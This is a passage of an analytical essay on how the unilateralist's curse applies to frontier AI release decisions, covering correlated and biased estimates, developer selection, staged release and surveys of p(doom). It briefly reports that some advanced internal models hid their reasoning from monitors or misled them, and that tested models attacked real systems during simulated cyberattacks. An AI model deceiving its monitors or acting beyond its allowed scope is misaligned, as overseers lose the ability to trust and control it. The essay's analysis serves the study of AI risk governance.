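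With the normally distributed errors that Bostrom and colleagues assume, the chance of a mistake does approach zero as the group grows, provided that the threshold rises with it. With a hundred actors and a threshold of 2.5, somebody takes a step with V* = −1 only about 2% of the time, and the group misses a step with V* = +1 about once in a thousand cases. This is possible because large normal errors are so rare that a high enough estimate from one actor can be arbitrarily strong evidence that the step is good. A favourable impression that is right 75% of the time, by contrast, never gives better odds than three to one.

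Real estimates of AI risk probably don't behave like this. An extremely favourable estimate may come from a mistake in the analysis, such as a test that failed to detect a dangerous skill, and such mistakes may not become rarer with size as normally distributed errors do. In that case developers are more like the scientists with yes-or-no impressions, and a substantial risk would remain even if they reasoned perfectly.

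### The swing voter's curse

Voters face a related problem. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1996) analyses two-candidate elections in which some voters know less than others about which candidate would be better. It finds that a poorly informed voter with no partisan preference does better to abstain than to vote for either candidate, even if voting takes no time, effort or money.

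In an election with only two voters, one of whom knows which candidate is better, the uninformed voter's ballot can only make the result worse. It changes nothing if the two agree, and it turns the right result into a tie if they disagree.

Like the deciding actor, this voter considers only the cases in which their choice makes a difference. But a voter who abstains leaves the decision to people who know more. When a developer holds back, whoever is most optimistic still decides, so its restraint does much less good than the voter's abstention unless the other developers are careful too.

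### What the method demands of an AI developer

In Bostrom and colleagues' calculation, the actors know the prior and the distribution of the errors, and they know that the errors are independent and that the others are using the same strategy. They also have to know or estimate how many others there are. Leaving independence aside, a developer deciding whether to release a model would have trouble knowing or estimating any of these.

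The number of actors should include only those that could take the step and would hold back because they judged it harmful. A company that holds back because it lacks the necessary model has revealed nothing about the step, but outsiders can find it hard to tell which reason applies. If six developers face a step with V* = −1 and each believes that only one other could take it, they will use the threshold for two actors, 0.54, and there is a 32% chance that at least one goes ahead. With the correct threshold for six, the chance is about 7%.

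The prior is at least as important. If two developers think steps of this kind are worth +1 on average, the right threshold falls from 0.54 to about −0.1, so they should go ahead even on slightly negative estimates. If they think the average is −1, the threshold rises to about 1.26. Ben-Haim objects to Smith and Winkler's remedy by asking where such probability distributions come from. Companies that run experiments on their websites can build a prior from the results of earlier experiments. Even for them, *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian results are sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when someone has picked out the best results. Developers of frontier models have no comparable record of dangerous releases with measured total benefit and harm. Two of them could reason perfectly as deciding actors and still disagree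 because one expects new technology to turn out well and the other does not.

Misjudging the size of the errors can cancel the benefit of the correction. Suppose that four developers use a threshold of 1 because they think a typical error is 1, but it is really 2. The chance that at least one of them takes a step with V* = −1 is then 50%, the same as if the typical error were 1 and they had made no correction.

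A developer also has to guess what rule the others are using. If one of four developers acts on any positive estimate while the other three use the threshold, the probability of a mistake at V* = −1 rises from 9% to 21%. If three of the four act on any positive estimate, the fourth's best threshold is about 2.5, because all three holding back would be strong evidence against the step. But the fourth's caution has little effect, since there is a 40% chance that at least one of the others goes ahead anyway. If a developer believes that the others would never act whatever they thought, their restraint is no evidence and the developer's best threshold goes back to zero.

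Even when people have the information they need, it is unclear whether they can do the reasoning. Thaler describes a problem in which a buyer bids for a company. The company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its present owners, with all values equally likely, and 50% more to the buyer. The owners know the value and accept any bid that covers it. Most people bid between $50 and $75, but the right bid is nothing. If the owners accept $60, the company is worth at most $60 to them, so on average it is worth $30 to them and $45 to the buyer. The buyer has to ask what the company is worth given that the owners accept, much as a deciding actor has to ask what a step is worth given that the others hold back. In a later experiment, 69 business students played the game 20 times, with money at stake and feedback after each round, and only five learned to bid a dollar or less.

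Bidders also tend to misjudge how they should respond to having more rivals. In experiments by Kagel and Levin, groups of three to five people made about 65% of the profit that theory predicted, but groups of six or seven lost money because people bid more aggressively against more rivals when they should have become more cautious. In a similar study, managers from construction firms, who bid for contracts all the time, did no better than students. The experimenters thought that the managers had learned rules of thumb that protected them in their own trade but didn't transfer to a new setting. Decisions about releasing new kinds of AI model are a new setting for everyone, and developers have far fewer past decisions to learn from than construction managers do.

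Other evidence is more encouraging. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of federal auctions that found impressively rational bidding by firms, and an experiment in which individual jurors took account of when their votes would matter. In *The Swing Voters Curse in the Laboratory*, participants adjusted their behaviour as if they understood the curse. Their adjustment was incomplete, but overall results such as turnout came close to the theory's predictions. Unlike a student in a laboratory, a company can hire people to do the calculation. Bostrom and colleagues nevertheless think the full Bayesian method might typically be infeasible, because people have limited powers of calculation and the value of a real action seldom comes as a single number.

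A developer does not always need the correction. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug on a computer and sees a warning of possible side effects. He argues that the researcher should pass the drug on because many later stages of testing can catch such problems. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that sends a model to outside testers who can stop its release. It would not apply to an open-weight release, because no later stage can catch the mistake. Armstrong thinks extra caution is most necessary where society has not yet built such safeguards.

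## Where frontier AI development departs from the model's assumptions

The 58% chance that at least one of five actors takes a step with V* = −1 assumes that their errors are independent and unbiased, that their opinions played no part in making them able to act, and that the step is a single yes-or-no choice with the same value whoever makes it. The correction in the last section also requires each actor to know how many others could act. Frontier AI development in 2026 meets none of these conditions exactly, and some of the departures raise the risk while others lower it. Later sections cover the separate assumption that actors aim at the common good, since developers may differ in their values or race one another.

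### Errors that developers share

Frontier developers learn from the same published research, use many of the same benchmarks and hire one another's staff. They also manage risk in similar ways. Anthropic published the first framework for catastrophic risks from AI, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund). If this shared approach overlooks a danger, several companies will probably miss it.

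Some developers also rely on the same outside evaluator, the security company Irregular, which tests unreleased models by having them carry out simulated cyberattacks. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a test scenario whose target had an invented company name that turned out to match a real internet domain. The models could reach the internet, although nobody had intended it, and in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations a model attacked real systems. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's confirmation that breaches at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all came from this issue. The flaw concerned the safety of a test, and there is no sign that it distorted anyone's estimate of a model's dangers. But a faulty measurement of a dangerous skill could reach all of an evaluator's customers in the same way.

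To see what shared errors do to the curse, we can split each developer's error into a part that all developers have in common and a private part:

error = √ρ × common part + √(1 − ρ) × private part

Both parts follow the standard normal distribution, so each error still has a standard deviation of 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two developers' errors. With five developers, V* = −1 and ρ = 0.5, a developer holds back if its error is below 1. If the common part is c, a developer holds back with probability Φ(1.414 − c).

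When c is 0, each developer has a 92% chance of holding back, and all five hold back 66% of the time. When c is 1, the shared evidence is misleadingly favourable, and these figures drop to 66% and 13%. Averaged over all values of c, all five hold back 59% of the time, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%, down from 58%.

| Correlation between errors | At least one of five goes ahead | A majority would go ahead | All five would go ahead |
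|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 3% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 11% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse because the most optimistic developer's estimate differs less from the others'. They also make it much more likely that all the developers are wrong at once. At a correlation of 0.5, a majority of the five developers would approve the harmful step 11% of the time instead of 3%, so voting protects them less.

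The deciding actor's correction also changes, because it learns less from the others' restraint if their estimates contain much the same error as its own. Repeating the last section's derivation for two actors whose errors have correlation ρ = 0.5 gives a threshold of 0.39 instead of 0.54.

The correlation between developers' errors is unknown, but researchers have measured it for their models. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for forecasts on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If developers' errors were correlated at 0.77, the chance that one of the five goes ahead would be about 32%. Models' errors about world events are a loose guide to companies' errors about their own products, so the figure of 0.5 is only an illustration.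 The companies' judgments could become more alike if their staff took advice from similar models. Spiro looked for that kind of influence on human forecasters and did not find it, but the study was too small to rule it out.

Correlated errors reduce the benefit of pooling developers' judgments more than they reduce the risk that one of them acts rashly. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) tested ten copies of one model in a simulated prediction market. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, which made them worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent forecasters is N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the size of the group and ρ is the correlation between its members' errors. By this formula,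 five developers with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent forecasters. Yet the chance that at least one of the five takes a mistaken step is 41%, about the same as for three independent actors (40%).

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar weakness in voting. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the fifteen models answered correctly, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Part of the gap may come from giving weak models an equal vote. But when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

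### Pressure towards favourable estimates

The model assumes that developers' errors are as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. But a developer that holds back an AI system gives up revenue and prestige, so even people who want to consider only the common good may find it easier to read the evidence as favoring release.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that risk assessment under the old policy felt "subject to distortive pressures". Williams and Freund explain that reaching a higher danger threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached it. Karnofsky was defending the change, so he had some reason to stress the old policy's faults, but the admission also reflects poorly on his employer.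 The new policy drops the commitment to pause, which removes one reason to judge a model safe, but the commercial reason remains.

In November 2026, Axios reported on the debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic about their unreleased models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays the report, some employees also feared that executives would put profits before safety. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back releases even when this was costly. Neither the employees' fear nor Anthropic's reply shows how large any bias is.

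A small upward bias in every estimate could cancel the whole effect of the shared errors. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, a bias of about a third of a typical error raises the chance that at least one of the five developers takes the mistaken step from 41% back to 58%, and a bias of half a typical error raises it to 65%. A lone developer with the smaller bias would take the step 26% of the time instead of 16%, a difference that would be hard to detect from a handful of decisions.

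A developer that reasons as the deciding actor can still have a bias it is unaware of. If four independent developers use the threshold of 1 but each unknowingly overrates a step with V* = −1 by half a typical error, the chance that at least one takes it is 24%, not 9%. Some pressures counter this bias, such as the fear of blame that made people more cautious in the experiments by Lewis and colleagues. A company that expects lawsuits or new regulation after a disaster may feel the same fear.

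### Who becomes a developer

The model takes the number of actors as given and does not explain how they became able to act. Training a frontier AI system takes years of work and a great deal of money, and an organisation that thought the technology too dangerous would be unlikely to spend either. It would then have no system to withhold, and its pessimistic estimate would not be counted.

Suppose ten organisations could have become frontier developers, with independent errors in their estimates of a step with V* = −1, and only the five with the most favourable estimates did. These five always include the organisation with the highest estimate, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 82%, the same as for ten actors. This assumes that each company decides on the step using the estimate that led it to build. If companies judge the step afresh, the chance falls towards 58%, the figure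 for five actors.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the same difficulty about voting. If only those who can take a step may vote on it, the vote leaves out people who could have acquired the ability but stopped because they judged the step harmful. In the example, a majority of the five optimists would approve the step 20% of the time, compared with 3% for a majority of five actors chosen without regard to their opinions.

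Selection can continue inside a company as worried employees leave. Holod's *СМИ* (2025) cites an Axios count of at least ten people, several of them senior managers, who had left leading AI companies by June 2025 over the dangers of the technology. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* relays the November 2026 Axios report, in which some of those who had stayed wanted their companies to stop training new models altogether. If such people leave, the average opinion among those who remain becomes more favourable to development, though a public resignation may also make outsiders more cautious.

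*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes several heads of these companies acknowledging the danger, and reports that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part because he believes superintelligence would be built without him. Someone who enters because of what they expect rivals to do may judge a particular release as soberly as anyone else, so the selection effect is likely to be weaker than in the ten-organisation example. It would be strongest for companies that entered because they thought the dangers were exaggerated.

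### Whose safeguards are better

In the model, a step has the same value whoever takes it, but developers often claim otherwise. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic defends its new policy by arguing that less responsible companies could take the lead if it slowed down alone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls this kind of reasoning "benevolent preemption", in which a developer thinks its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own and concludes that the danger is greater if a rival gets there first.

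If a developer's safeguards really are better than its rivals', the curse is weaker for that developer. A rival may hold back a model because its own filters are poor, which is only weak evidence against releasing a model with good ones, so the developer has less reason to distrust its own estimate. But its opinion of its safeguards is also an estimate, and outsiders can't easily check it. Suppose that five developers are equally careful, but each believes its safeguards are better than the others' and so adds half a typical error to its estimate of the value of its own release. With independent errors and V* = −1, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises from 58% to 84%, even though their judgment of the technology itself hasn't changed.

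Differences in safeguards matter less in an open-weight release, because users can remove the safeguards, and a dangerous skill is much the same whoever published it. Irregular says that its incidents reveal nothing notable about any one model, because most frontier models would have found the real target easy to break into. The company has an interest in playing the incidents down, but if it is right, the assumption fits open-weight releases fairly well. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that the American government planned to leave open-weight models out of its voluntary testing.

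Anthropic's new policy also promises to try to match a competitor's safeguards where they are more effective and the cost is comparable. If other companies made the same promise and kept it, their safeguards would become more alike and the model's assumption would become more accurate.

### Release in stages

A developer rarely faces one choice between releasing a model to everyone and never releasing it. Business Today reports that one approach under consideration is to offer advanced systems through business, scientific and mathematical applications, without releasing their full capabilities to the public. Anthropic has also delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. A developer that starts with a narrow release risks less if its first judgment is wrong, and it can learn from the result. If what it learns makes its later estimates more accurate, the curse is weaker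 when it decides on wide release.

Experience does not always quickly settle how large a risk is. Anthropic introduced stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of AI helping with chemical and biological weapons was low. Karnofsky writes that more than nine months later, after much work including a randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

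Staging reduces the harm from each mistake but gives developers more opportunities to make one, and the early stages carry risks too. The breaches in Irregular's tests happened before the evaluated models were due for release, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that holds back can also reconsider every few months, so its decision is seldom final. If five developers each judge the same step twice, with independent errors each time, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 82%, the same as for ten developers judging it once. A company's second judgment usually resembles its first, so the real increase would be smaller.

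### What rivals keep secret

Rivals are hard to count because companies often don't release their strongest models and usually keep the figures that would show their progress secret. In November 2026, OpenAI published some of its figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. It reports internal measurements of log-perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's own test data, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

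Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, comparable figures from other laboratories are not available, so OpenAI cannot yet see where they stand in the same way. Even if rivals published their figures, companies test on different data, so 0.76 at one company need not mean the same as 0.76 at another.

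Secrecy can make a developer too willing or too reluctant to release a model. A developer that counts only public models may underestimate how many rivals it has and set its threshold too low, like the six developers in the last section's example. If it overestimates the number of secret rivals, it will be too cautious. It may instead abandon caution if it assumes that one of them is about to release anyway.

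Secrecy also hides which errors are shared. Irregular told the developers about its faulty test in late July. Anthropic disclosed its case on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google in mid-September, and Irregular delayed its own account until the relevant customers had gone public. In the meantime, the press reported the breakouts as separate incidents at different companies. Anyone who counted them as independent warnings about the models would have overestimated the evidence. Clean results can mislead just as easily. If four companies report clean results from the same evaluator and its test is faulty, all four results are worthless.

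### The direction of each effect

The table summarises the effects for a step with V* = −1. Unless otherwise noted, each percentage is for five developers and results from changing one assumption while keeping the others. With no assumptions changed, the figure is 58%.

| The model assumes | In frontier AI in 2026 | Effect on the curse |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Developers share methods, staff and evaluators | Weaker (41% at a correlation of 0.5), but everyone is wrong together more often |
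| Unbiased errors | Revenue and prestige favour going ahead | Stronger (84% with a bias of half a typical error) |
| A given set of actors | Those who think AI too dangerous tend not to build it | Stronger (up to 82% if the five are the optimistic half of ten) |
| The same value whoever acts | Developers claim better safeguards than their rivals | Weaker if the claim is true, stronger if it is mistaken |
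| One yes-or-no step | Developers release in stages, can partly withdraw, and can reconsider | Less harm from each mistake, but more chances to make one |
| A known number of actors | The strongest models are often secret | Stronger if developers undercount their rivals, weaker if they overcount |

The 58% figure is not a valid estimate for AI, and there is no measured figure to replace it, because nobody knows the size of the correlation, the bias or the selection effect. The central result still holds that a harmful step becomes more likely as more developers are able to take it, unless they all make exactly the same errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the probability is 16% for one developer, 41% for five, 54% for ten and 65% for twenty. With independent errors it would be 97% for twenty, so shared errors slow the increase considerably but do not stop it.

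The unilateralist's curse applies most directly when several developers hold comparable models and any of them could publish the weights. It applies less directly when companies offer access through an interface, where safeguards differ and a company can correct some of its mistakes.

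## How far apart AI developers are in their beliefs about catastrophic risk

In the invented example of six developers judging the same release, doubling their errors raised the chance that at least one goes ahead from 47% to 84%, so it matters a lot how widely real developers' estimates differ. Developers rarely publish a probability of catastrophe for a particular model, but many of their leaders and staff have said how likely they think AI is to destroy humanity, a figure known in the industry as p(doom). Several organisations have also asked AI researchers similar questions.

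### What leaders and staff have said

Many of the recent estimates followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and added, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

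A few days later Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but he would not give a number. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he objected that a single percentage makes the outcome sound like a roll of the dice, when it depends on what companies and governments do.

The table lists the main statements, newest first. The non-profit Palisade Research filmed the interviews with Nanda and Irving, which SMARTmania summarises in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Williams's figure comes from *Will AI kill us all* (2026), which repeats it from a news report. LeCun's remark comes from Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), and the 2025 entries come from Holod.

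| Date | Who | Estimate | Of what | Time span and condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2026 | Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction | none stated |
| Autumn 2026 | Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | human extinction | none stated |
| September 2026 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | no number | "something going wrong" | "very low" on the right path, possibly "even higher" than the usual figures on the wrong one |
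| September 2026 | Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | human extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | more than 10% | AI killing all humans | within ten years |
| By September 2026 | Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | doom, undefined | none stated |
| By June 2025 | Elon Musk, maker of Grok | 20% | AI destroying humanity | none stated |
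| By June 2025 | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | AI destroying humanity | none stated |
| By June 2025 | Sundar Pichai, Google | "rather high" | AI destroying humanity | none stated |

OpenAI's leaders have spoken in similar terms without giving a number. Its head, Sam Altman, said that "we are just sailing in unknown waters", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the present time "calls for extreme caution", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

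Company heads' estimates of catastrophic risk range only from 10% to 25%, a threefold difference in odds. But sceptics seldom give a number, so this range probably leaves out the lowest estimates. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control". A developer that shared his view would have a reason to publish models that others hold back.

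The beliefs of Chinese developers are harder to determine. Axios reported on a comparison of companies' safety practices that gave DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (the name Zhipu AI uses abroad) failing marks for safety frameworks because they had published none. Meta and xAI had frameworks but no commitment to safety monitoring. A missing framework does not show what a company's leaders believe, so rivals have to guess.

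### What surveys of researchers have found

In November 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought nobody knows enough to estimate it.

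From 1 to 9 October, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good. Nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

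AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, with four rounds since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round, which drew on 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. One question asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

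AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The median doubled to 10%, while the mean hardly moved, at 18.3%. This may be because people favour round answers such as 5% and 10%, so a modest change of opinion can move the median from one to the other.

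The replies also allow a rough estimate of the spread. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. The median is therefore about 10%, which is 1.10 below 25% in log-odds. If the log-odds are normally distributed, a value that 26% of respondents exceed lies 0.64 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation is 1.10 / 0.64, or about 1.7. Raising the standard deviation in the six-developer example from 1 to 1.7 increases the chance that at least one developer releases the model from 47% to 79%.

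That figure is probably too high for real developers. Researchers who understand the question differently will give different answers even if they agree about the facts, and developers have many errors in common. The people who make release decisions are also largely missing from the sample. Portfolio notes that staff of frontier companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

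For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks, but interviewees at universities were more sceptical than those at frontier companies that it would lead to explosive growth. More replies from frontier companies might therefore have raised the median.

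Some researchers refuse to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round because he thought many of its questions assumed that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If others with low estimates did the same, the published median is too high. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

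### How developers rate their own models

Companies formally rate whether a particular model has reached a defined level of danger. In August 2026 the two leading companies reached different conclusions about their own models. OpenAI could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, so it introduced new safety practices and slowed the release. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August and said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

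These ratings are hard to convert into probabilities. A company that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability may think the chance that the model has it is 5%, or 50%. A stricter company can therefore give a worse rating to a safer model. OpenAI and Anthropic also rated different models, so their ratings are not estimates of the same quantity.

### Disagreement inside companies

Disagreement can be as wide within a company as between companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models are safe to release. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, said that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning from the people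 monitoring them or misled them about it. Some thought researchers could fix these problems.

Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. But Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising advanced models at Anthropic, had written in September that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Both accounts could be true if executives worry about AI in general but trust the safeguards on their next model. Marks was writing about extinction and similar outcomes, whereas Mills's sources were discussing models that their companies might soon release. Those sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models they discussed.

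Insiders and outsiders probably disagree partly because they see different evidence. Parekh (2026) calculates in *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* that one research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens (pieces of words a model processes) in about 36 hours, around ten times what a subscriber on a $200 monthly plan could use in that time. The run also used a model that the public could not buy.

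Critics think the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and invite regulation that favours them. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, another of Palisade's interviewees, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. This suspicion fits Coxon less well, because he left before his stock options vested, according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*.

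People with similar fears have also made opposite choices. Nanda stays at Google DeepMind because he believes his work directly reduces the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. But not every departure shows what someone believed about the risk. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" when he resigned in February 2026 but did not say exactly why he was leaving.

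### Why the numbers are hard to compare

The estimates refer to different events. Hubinger's event is the death of every human being, while the AI Impacts question also includes permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a much wider definition, asking 272 experts about catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They put the probability above 10% for 18 of 24 risks, and the highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities. That is close to Musk's 20%, but his estimate is for the end of humanity.

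Time spans also change as people repeat an estimate. Hubinger's "next decade" ends in 2036. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly in the article, but its summary gives the period as "this decade", and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, writes "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% over the first four, so shortening the period to end in 2030 more than doubles his estimate for those years.

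Conditions can matter even more. At a constant yearly rate, Williams's 70% in three years is a 33% risk each year, against about 1% for Hubinger. But Williams assumed that there would be no regulation or coordinated slowdown. If he thought such measures had an even chance of arriving, and would cut the risk to 5%, his overall estimate would be about 38%. (The 5% and the even chance are invented.)

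Small changes in a question can produce large differences in the answers. In 2024, AI Impacts asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2042. When it asked about the automation of every occupation, a similar-sounding question, the date was 2098. Who is asked matters at least as much. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to an adapted version of the extinction question was about 50%, ten times the 2023 researchers' figure. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, and the adapted question asked about "unimpeded" development.

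The numbers also don't come from a calculation that others could check. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose own estimate is 10–20%, said that anyone who gives such a probability is making a "wild guess". Shendruk objects that a figure like 10% lends scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it.

The most serious difficulty for the model is that p(doom) measures the total risk from AI, whereas a developer decides whether to take a particular step. Suppose a company puts the total risk at 20% if it keeps building, and at 22% if it stops and leaves the field to less careful rivals. It therefore thinks continuing reduces the risk by two percentage points. A second company may put the total risk at 5% but think its next release would add one point. The first company's estimate of the total risk is at least ten percentage points higher than that of most sceptics, yet it judges its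 own step more favourably than the second company judges its release.

### Whose view sets the pace

In the unilateralist's curse model, whoever judges an action most favourably, among those able to take it, decides for everyone. The least worried developers did not lead in 2026 and the most worried did not fall behind, contrary to what would be expected if p(doom) were the relevant judgment. By spring, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in revenue from business customers, and OpenAI answered with a model that quickly ranked near the top, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). Both companies employ people who have given some of the highest estimates of p(doom). LeCun, the best-known sceptic, has no model among the leaders.

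Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas those at Anthropic understood the stakes but believed that no one else would act responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), Marks also says that companies keep building because they fear "less responsible" competitors and face commercial pressure. If Coxon is right, a company can be among the most pessimistic about AI and still judge its own next step more favourably than anyone else does.

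Going ahead makes sense for a developer with a high risk estimate only if its break-even risk is also high. At a 20% risk, the catastrophe can be at most four times as bad as success is good. At 10%, it can be up to nine times as bad. Developers may differ because of mistakes about the risk or because of what they value, and their public estimates are not enough to tell which.

Decisions about particular models fit the idea better, because each company was judging a specific step. In August OpenAI slowed Astra while Anthropic saw no need for a pause. OpenAI's caution affected its own release for a limited time. The British government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in early September, before its public release, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that on 18 November the company disclosed temporary halts to some training runs and a delay to GPT-6.2's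 predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

A company may keep a model internal for reasons other than caution. In its August report, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which staff used heavily for coding and other work, and said it had no plans to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). A rival that took Model 2 as a sign of Anthropic's pessimism could be misreading an ordinary research decision.

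In June 2026, after American government controls led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI chose to release it in stages. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, objected that the country would depart from its strategy of winning the AI race "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). While these restrictions lasted, the more cautious judgment prevailed because someone other than the developer could block a release.

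The events of the autumn are a clearer test. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging companies to slow the improvement of AI models, and Altman and Musk publicly supported him. Within ten weeks Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all released new leading models, and Moonshot AI had published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The companies may still have slowed down; nobody outside them knows what they would otherwise have released. But Moonshot's weights became available to everyone regardless of what Amodei, Altman and Musk believed. It is unknown whether Moonshot thought the risk was lower or had other reasons for publishing them.

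According to SMARTmania, Irving thinks that companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another and could stop on their own. In the model, one company stopping helps less than it seems to. With five independent developers and V* = −1, the chance that somebody takes the step falls from 58% to 50% if one developer is removed at random. If the most worried of the five stops, the chance stays at 58%, because the developer with the most favourable estimate remains.

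## Errors of estimation and differences of values

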